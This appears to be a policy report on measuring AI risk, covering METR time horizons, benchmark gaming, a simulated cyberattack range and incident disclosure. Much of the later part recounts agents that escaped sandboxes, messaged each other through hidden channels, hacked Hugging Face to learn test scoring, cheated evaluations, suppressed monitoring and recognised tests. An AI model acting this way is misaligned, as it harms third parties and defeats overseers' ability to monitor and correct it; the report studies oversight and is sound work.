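| Normal average per quarter | Alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of catching a doubling in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
| 1 | 4 or more | 2% | 14% |
| 1 | 3 or more | 8% | 32% |

With ten events in a normal quarter, the alarm goes off falsely about once every five years and usually catches a doubling in the first quarter. With one event in a normal quarter, an alarm set at four or more misses a doubling about six times out of seven. Lowering the threshold to three catches somewhat more doublings but makes false alarms four times as common.

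Waiting for more data delays the alarm, which can still miss a real increase. A regulator who counted these rare events over a whole year would expect four. Setting the alarm at eight or more would give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but it would catch a doubling of the underlying rate only 55% of the time.

Real incidents are often less independent than the formula assumes, because thousands of copies of a model can share one flaw. The count then varies more than a Poisson distribution predicts, so false alarms become more common. Grouping incidents with the same cause would help, but whether repeats of a failure are one incident or many is an open problem in the field, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

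### Why near misses belong in the count

Disasters are too rare for a quarterly count to quickly reveal a doubling in their rate, but near misses can be common enough. If there were ten near misses for every disaster, and both had the same causes, a regulator who counted near misses would have the first alarm in the table instead of the second.

Counting the cases that safeguards contained also reveals changes that a steady number of failures can hide. Suppose agents try to leave their sandboxes 10 times in one year and succeed twice, then try 40 times the next year and again succeed twice. A count of successful escapes would show no change. Counting the contained attempts too would show that attempts had quadrupled and that the safeguards had stopped 95% of them, up from 80%. *Deviant Machines* argues for reporting contained cases as well as failures.

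Near misses predict disasters less well if the two have different causes. For example, a hundred cases of an agent visiting the wrong website may reveal little about the chance that an agent will help to build a weapon. Companies can also overlook a near miss more easily than an accident with victims, so the share they disclose is likely to be lower and less stable. A regulator therefore needs to define near misses narrowly and audit how companies report them.

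Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses incident reporting partly by whether it explicitly covers near misses.

### Where the properties conflict

An indicator rarely gets a good grade for everything, because improving one property can make another worse.

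*Salience and validity* conflict when an accurate figure needs qualifications that people won't remember. "Twelve escapes this quarter" is easy to report. "Twelve disclosed escapes, at an estimated detection rate of 50%, from twice as much use as last quarter" is more informative but would make a poor headline. An agency can put the simple number first and the rest in a table for regulators, provided the simple number doesn't give the wrong impression of the trend. The agency should decide whether to headline the total or the rate before it sees the results, because the two can show different trends, for instance if use doubles and escapes per hour halve.

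*Speed and verification* conflict because checking takes time. An agency that publishes every report immediately will include duplicates and false alarms, while one that investigates each report first may publish too late for anyone to act. An agency can instead publish a provisional count and revise it later. The European Commission's draft template for incident reports similarly asks companies for a likely cause at first and the definitive cause in the final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. But voters may remember the first figure and never see the correction. If an indicator triggers action, a provisional figure could lead to something easy to reverse, such as an inspection, while a costly restriction would have to wait for the verified figure.

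Counts are comparable over time only if their categories stay the same, but fixed categories become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technical method from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Continually updating the categories would solve that problem but make earlier and later counts impossible to compare.

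Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers often measure a new model's risk against their previous model or a competitor's, which can hide a gradual rise. If each new model were 10% riskier than the one before, every release would look like a small change, but comparison with a fixed baseline would show that the risk was about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

Some questions in the CDC's survey of health behaviour are uniform enough to compare states, and each state can add others about local concerns. An incident count could make a similar compromise by keeping one permanent category, such as loss-of-control incidents, and revising the subcategories every year. The permanent category should describe what happened rather than the technology involved, so that it still applies when the technology changes.

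## Measures of what AI systems can do

Capability evaluations give early warning, but most are scored as a percentage of correct answers, which few voters can interpret. The best-known exception is scored in hours of human work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

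METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

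The model then attempts each task six times, working as an agent. METR's staff check the results for cheating and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. METR publishes both horizons, and the 80% horizon is more useful for judging what a model does dependably.

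A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

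### Hours of work as a unit

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round figures.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

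Nearly everyone knows what half an hour's or a day's work is, so the table makes sense to people who have never seen the tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that no other data on AI has caught the public's attention the way METR's chart has. But the people it describes as obsessed with the chart are mostly researchers, investors and industry watchers, and nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary voters could restate the chart's finding.

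*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

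The speed of the trend depends on which years and tasks analysts include. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models (METR, 2026). A forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon reaches about 39 hours (one working week) after a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, but about 200 hours (five working weeks) if it doubles every 89 days.

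### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

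METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots. The estimates differ so much because METR has few very long tasks, so the model's results on a handful of them largely determine the long-task end of the curve.

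METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but it would be a poor basis for an alarm, because an agency that uses the trend to interpret a doubtful measurement can't use that measurement to detect a break in the trend.

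The episode also shows how a trigger can fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that officials should reassess their plans once AI systems can complete software projects that last several weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol would have set off that trigger at 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, but would have fallen far short at 11.3 hours. A regulator would have to set the rule for scoring cheating before the test, because a company could otherwise argue for whichever rule suited it.

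The rate of cheating may be a useful indicator in its own right, since it reflects how readily a model breaks rules to reach a goal. But METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate, so testers would have to give every model the same instructions.

### METR's newer tests

METR has since relied less on a single number. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days, including a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the time-horizon chart, and found that some capabilities were still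 growing exponentially.

The same update reports weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below" a year before. Both can be true if a design has to be well above the bar before anyone would use it. These grades show progress that wouldn't appear in a pass-or-fail score, but they depend on the opinions of a few experts.

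### Test tasks and real work

Critics have long argued that the chart's tasks are too tidy. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. METR agrees that the tasks are unrealistic. The tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require an agent to work with others, and agents did worse on messier ones. METR's human testers also knew little about each project beforehand, so a task rated at 12 hours might take a company's own engineer much less time.

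Company records now allow a rough comparison between AI's test scores and its performance in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses figures on how AI performs inside Google and OpenAI to estimate an 80% time horizon for the companies' real work. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from test scores were 41 times the Google estimate and 33 times the OpenAI estimate.

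Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Dividing the projections by ten still leaves them three or four times too high. The comparison isn't exact, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and the projections used test scores to extend METR's series beyond what METR had measured.

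Performance on real work has at least improved along with test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The time horizon therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to whether AI is improving, but a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to it.

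### An index built from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is. A model that does well on hard tests gets a higher score than one that does equally well on easy tests. Epoch can add new tests as old ones become too easy, so the index can continue for longer than any single test.

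The drawback is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, but readers can't tell from those scores whether a 17-point gain is small or large.

Time horizons help interpret scores on the index. Naam notes that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures, and by 16.4 a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's recent estimates.

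This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers have made especially fast progress on those tasks because they can train models on them automatically. If models were improving more slowly at everything else, neither measure would show it.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%.

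In September ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. A newspaper could have accurately reported either that AI still failed more than a third of the test or that it solved almost all of it.

Both scores are valid. The standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted software shows what the model can do with better support. A regulator worried about danger should look at the higher score, since an attacker would also use the best software available. A series of scores over time must use the same software throughout, or the gain of 37 percentage points from the adapted software will look like progress between two models.

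### What saturation does to a series

A test reaches *saturation* when models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated in about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems at release in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the best score on FrontierMath as a whole rose only from about 10% to 25% in most of 2025. A regulator who extrapolated those scores in a straight line would have expected the test to remain useful for years.

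Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that AI models mainly drafted under human direction, find that leading tests often saturate within two years. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no way to plot a long-term trend. METR got round the problem by rating both easy and hard tasks by how long they take people, which let it compare models even when almost no questions suit both.

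But a common scale still needs tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. As models began to complete the longest tasks, METR could no longer tell how much longer a task they could handle. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its successor could have had double that horizon and still fallen well inside the range. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings from GPT-4 until the chart stopped being reliable in spring 2026, shortly before the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

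An agency can keep a series going by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, as with China's air monitors. METR did this in January but could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A regulator could require developers to keep old models available to testers.

Replacing a test can also change the result for a model that hasn't changed. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks to about three hours on the enlarged set.

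Saturation matters less when a test is used as a trigger. If a regulator wants to know only whether a model can carry out a particular attack, completing the whole test is enough to show that it can.

### Ways to move a score

The best-known danger is data contamination, when a model has already seen the test questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real software faults. It found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

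That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A model could solve every problem properly and still lose up to 16 points, which a model that had memorized the expected solutions might get. A rise near the top of the scale could therefore have come from more memorization as much as from better programming.

*Selective publication* is simpler, since a developer can run ten tests and announce only the best three. Independent testers don't fully solve the problem because they depend on developers for early access. METR says its reporting isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and it publishes a time horizon only once a model is public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an analyst who argues that the recent speed-up in progress is visible only if one counts companies' unreleased models. METR's November report on Anthropic used such internal evidence,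 but Anthropic had some of the key findings redacted.

Contracts can restrict publication too. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that drew on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns that the public shouldn't treat this kind of evaluation as formal oversight.

A developer that chooses the test set-up can change the score without changing the model. It can allow more computing time, more attempts or better tools, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. Whether a company wants a high or low score depends on how the score is used. Companies compete for the longest time horizon while it helps them advertise. If the same figure could delay a product, they would have a reason to test with weaker tools and a smaller budget.

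Finally, a model may *recognise a test* and behave differently in it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in the laboratory. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill, because a model can follow the rules when it expects to be watched but can't fake a correct proof. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that the skill is absent than a high score is that it is present. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

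Sarma and colleagues recommend that bodies outside the leading laboratories keep secret test questions under strict control, replace some every month and generate others during the test. These measures work well against contamination but do nothing about selective publication, which a regulator could prevent by requiring developers to register each test before running it.

### A simulated attack on a company network

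The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, which is closer to an actual danger. It built a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, in which an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a fictional company's systems.

The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released over 18 months, all with the same computing budget. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. Giving models ten times the budget improved results by up to 59%, so the institute has to report the budget along with the score. In April 2026, the institute announced that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

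"An AI system took over a simulated company network" is easy to understand and describes a danger that officials can prepare for. Counting the steps a model completes also shows progress long before any model finishes the attack. However, the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no security staff trying to stop the attack. Once models regularly finish, the institute will need a harder simulation, and the new results won't be directly comparable with the old ones, as happens with other tests.

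### Capability is not risk

Someone with a highly capable chatbot may still lack the equipment, patience or practical skill to do harm. The best evidence for this objection is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

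In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regulator relying on the virology score in the 2025 California report would probably have overestimated how much AI could help a beginner with laboratory work.

But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to reveal a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The volunteers also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out in early 2026.

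Supporters of capability measures can reply that indicators closer to harm arrive later. The institute's result for Claude Mythos Preview came about three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two events involved different companies' models, and one example proves little, but an official who read the April result had a reason to ask about sandbox security before July. Repeating the biology trial every year with current models would show whether the gap between written tests and laboratory work is closing.

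### Grades

The table applies the scoring sheet from the previous section. The salience grades are the least certain because they are based on press coverage and familiar units rather than voter surveys.

| Measure | Salience | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Validity | Power to show change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
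| ARC-AGI-3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| SWE-bench Verified | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| UK simulated network attack | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Biology trial | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |

The time horizon gets a poor grade for power because its confidence intervals in 2026 are wide, though METR's longer tasks may improve that grade. Its timeliness is only fair because METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model and never measures some important ones. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath measure real abilities, but solving puzzles or mathematics problems isn't linked clearly enough to harm for a regulator to act on the scores.

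The simulated attack is the strongest candidate for a trigger. A government institute with no product to sell runs it, and a regulator could fix the computing budget and the required number of successes in advance. The institute would also need the authority to test models before release without the developer's consent, because a company that expected to set off the trigger could otherwise refuse.

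## Counts of AI incidents

People who have never seen a capability evaluation can understand a count of incidents, such as "80 escapes", more easily than most capability scores. But when an AI system gets out of control, the company that runs it often decides whether anyone else finds out.

People compile these counts from news stories, legally required reports, companies' voluntary disclosures and searches of the public internet. Each source leaves out different incidents.

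### Collections of news stories

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it describes an AI incident and whether the database already includes that incident. In the first half of 2026, the database held about 1,360 incidents. The number of stories is larger because several can cover the same incident. For example, AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* lists six reports on a Chinese surveillance campaign as one incident, and two reports on the theft of access to AI cloud services as another.

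The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for this work. Its AI Incidents Monitor scans news from around the world, picks out stories that seem to describe harm from AI or a danger of it, and groups those about the same event. The software can process far more news than human editors can, but it may count one event twice if two newspapers describe it very differently. The monitor's total is in the thousands, but it includes dangers as well as harms, so it isn't comparable with the database's.

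Grouping reports by event stops a much-reported event from being counted many times. It doesn't correct for journalists who cover one event and then look for similar ones, which is one way that database entries about chatbots and self-harm could rise sixfold while the estimated harm rose by two thirds. Both collections also miss incidents inside companies that journalists never hear about. The Hugging Face attack became public because it had a victim outside OpenAI.

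### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents in this training were meant to work alone and without internet access, but their sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it.

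A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response didn't understand its significance. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. On 9 July one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day another found Hugging Face passwords left exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

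The agents spent about two and a half days there, running commands on dozens of servers and copying some private data. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests. METR, which investigated separately, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Some others declined, and one wrote after seeing the board that the activity was "clearly unethical".

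The investigators differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face's team thought the agents wanted the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's account supports METR's conclusion, since most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. An incident database that recorded the cause from Hugging Face's account would probably have had to correct it later.

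### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after agents had started attacking OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and made its own involvement public on 21 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different order of events, saying that OpenAI admitted it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, the victim knew about the break-in before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

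The table compares the attack with other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Event | OpenAI's discovery | Disclosure | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Access to an Australian health portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
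| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | About 11 months |
| Agents share work files over the public internet | April | Unclear | 16 September | About 5 months |
| An agent escapes and uses an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |

The Hugging Face attack took eight of the ten days to detect. OpenAI began a broad investigation 54 days after the agents first accessed the internet on 26 May, although one of its teams had noticed part of the problem within days. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

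The Australian case involved a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The two known dates don't show how much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed.

Detection had become much faster by 20 September, if the complaint is right that OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes. But the complaint also says the training run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had said in August that for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It isn't clear whether this alert was in that category.

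### Why so many cases surfaced after July

Three of the older cases in the table became public within a week of each other in September. A count by disclosure date would show a surge that month, even though the events go back to October 2025.

News attention caused at least part of the surge. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known about it but said nothing. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. Other companies also searched their records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents going back to April in which its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured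 tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

Databases could reduce this distortion by also plotting incidents by the date they happened. Counts for the most recent months would then be too low, because some incidents wouldn't have surfaced yet. Public health agencies have the same problem with slow laboratory reports, and they use past delays to estimate how many recent cases are still unreported. Delays for AI incidents have ranged from days to almost a year, so a similar estimate would be very uncertain.

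### What companies choose to disclose

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing *misalignment*, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish it.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for OpenAI's reports. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need slightly more investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have been handled as a complex case, so the framework sets no deadline for the cases that matter most to the public.

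OpenAI says that the reports describe individual cases and aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs, which is a fair warning because the company chooses which cases to report. It didn't disclose the German wiki episode because it didn't consider it a security incident and had already described similar behaviour. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI now finds it harder to maintain the distinction between security incidents and other misalignment, and that neither the company nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that isn't a security breach.

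Outside testers also select which incidents to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations. Staff had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, and after a quick review they kept the ones they thought most interesting. Readers can use the catalogue to learn what agents do, but can't use its length to estimate how often they do it.

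METR found no incident in its catalogue in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents get better at this, a company's incident count could fall because the company misses more incidents.

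### Searches of the public internet

Researchers can also count incidents without a company's help. They can look for files and messages that agents have left on websites, as Transluce did when it traced OpenAI's agents back to at least March. Or they can collect social media posts in which users describe an agent that deleted their files or lied about its work, and have people or software check each one.

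A company can't delete a message that its agent left on someone else's server. But an agent that breaks into a private system may leave nothing for the public to find. Counts based on users' posts also rise as a product becomes more popular. Some users invent or exaggerate stories, and a post that spreads widely encourages others to share similar ones. Researchers could partly correct for these effects by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the number of posts about the product.

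### The 27 and 80 figures

The best available figures on a frontier developer's disclosure rate come from the lawsuit. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued, according to IBTimes UK. If the 27 are among the 80, the calculation is simple:

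**Disclosure rate = 27 / 80 ≈ 34%**

Since the complaint says "over 80", on this reading the public had heard about no more than 34% of the incidents OpenAI knew of, and a smaller share of those that happened. If OpenAI had detected only half of its incidents, for example, the public would have heard about 17% at most.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In reply, the state points to the Australian portal. The OpenAI statements quoted by news outlets don't address the 27 or the 80.

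The two numbers may also count different things. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents aren't 80 successful attacks. In some, an agent may only have opened a forbidden website, and OpenAI may have thought these too minor to publish. The 80 cover testing, while the 27 might include agents doing ordinary work inside the company. One public report might describe several incidents that OpenAI listed separately for the state. Some of the 80 may still be under investigation.

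The table shows how much these differences could matter. The numbers in its last three rows are invented.

| Assumption | Calculation | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 are among the 80 | 27 / 80 | 34% |
| Only 20 of the 27 happened during testing | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| The 27 reports cover 40 of the incidents on the state's list | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| 30 of the 80 are still under investigation, so they don't count yet | 27 / 50 | 54% |

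A list giving the date of each incident and what the agent did would settle most of this. The complaint says that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and instead sent public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, thinks the lawsuit could produce a fuller account because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement before trial could prevent that.

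NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the 80 are more than outside researchers have found on their own.

### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could in principle produce a more complete count, because companies that leave out an incident risk a penalty. The main rules differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must report.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
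|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents, in terms modelled on California's | 72 hours | An annual report by a state office |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, which mainly means actual harm | "Without undue delay" | No publication required |
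| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the type | No publication required |

The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it looks the most likely of these rules to cover the Hugging Face attack. It still may not apply, because the AI Act regulates models that companies offer on the European market, and the model behind most of the attack was internal. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part.

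California keeps the individual reports confidential. That may make companies more candid, but until the first summary appears in 2027 nobody outside the government can tell how many reports the state has received.

### Did the attack meet California's definition?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and an event has to meet only one of them.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
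|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The known damage was far smaller | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
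| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents got round the controls and used hidden channels | Arguable |

The last part has an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception. The exception probably doesn't apply here, because ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, not whether they deceive their developer. It is less clear whether sending messages through hidden channels amounts to deception, and whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which supports the case for reporting it, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check what OpenAI decided.

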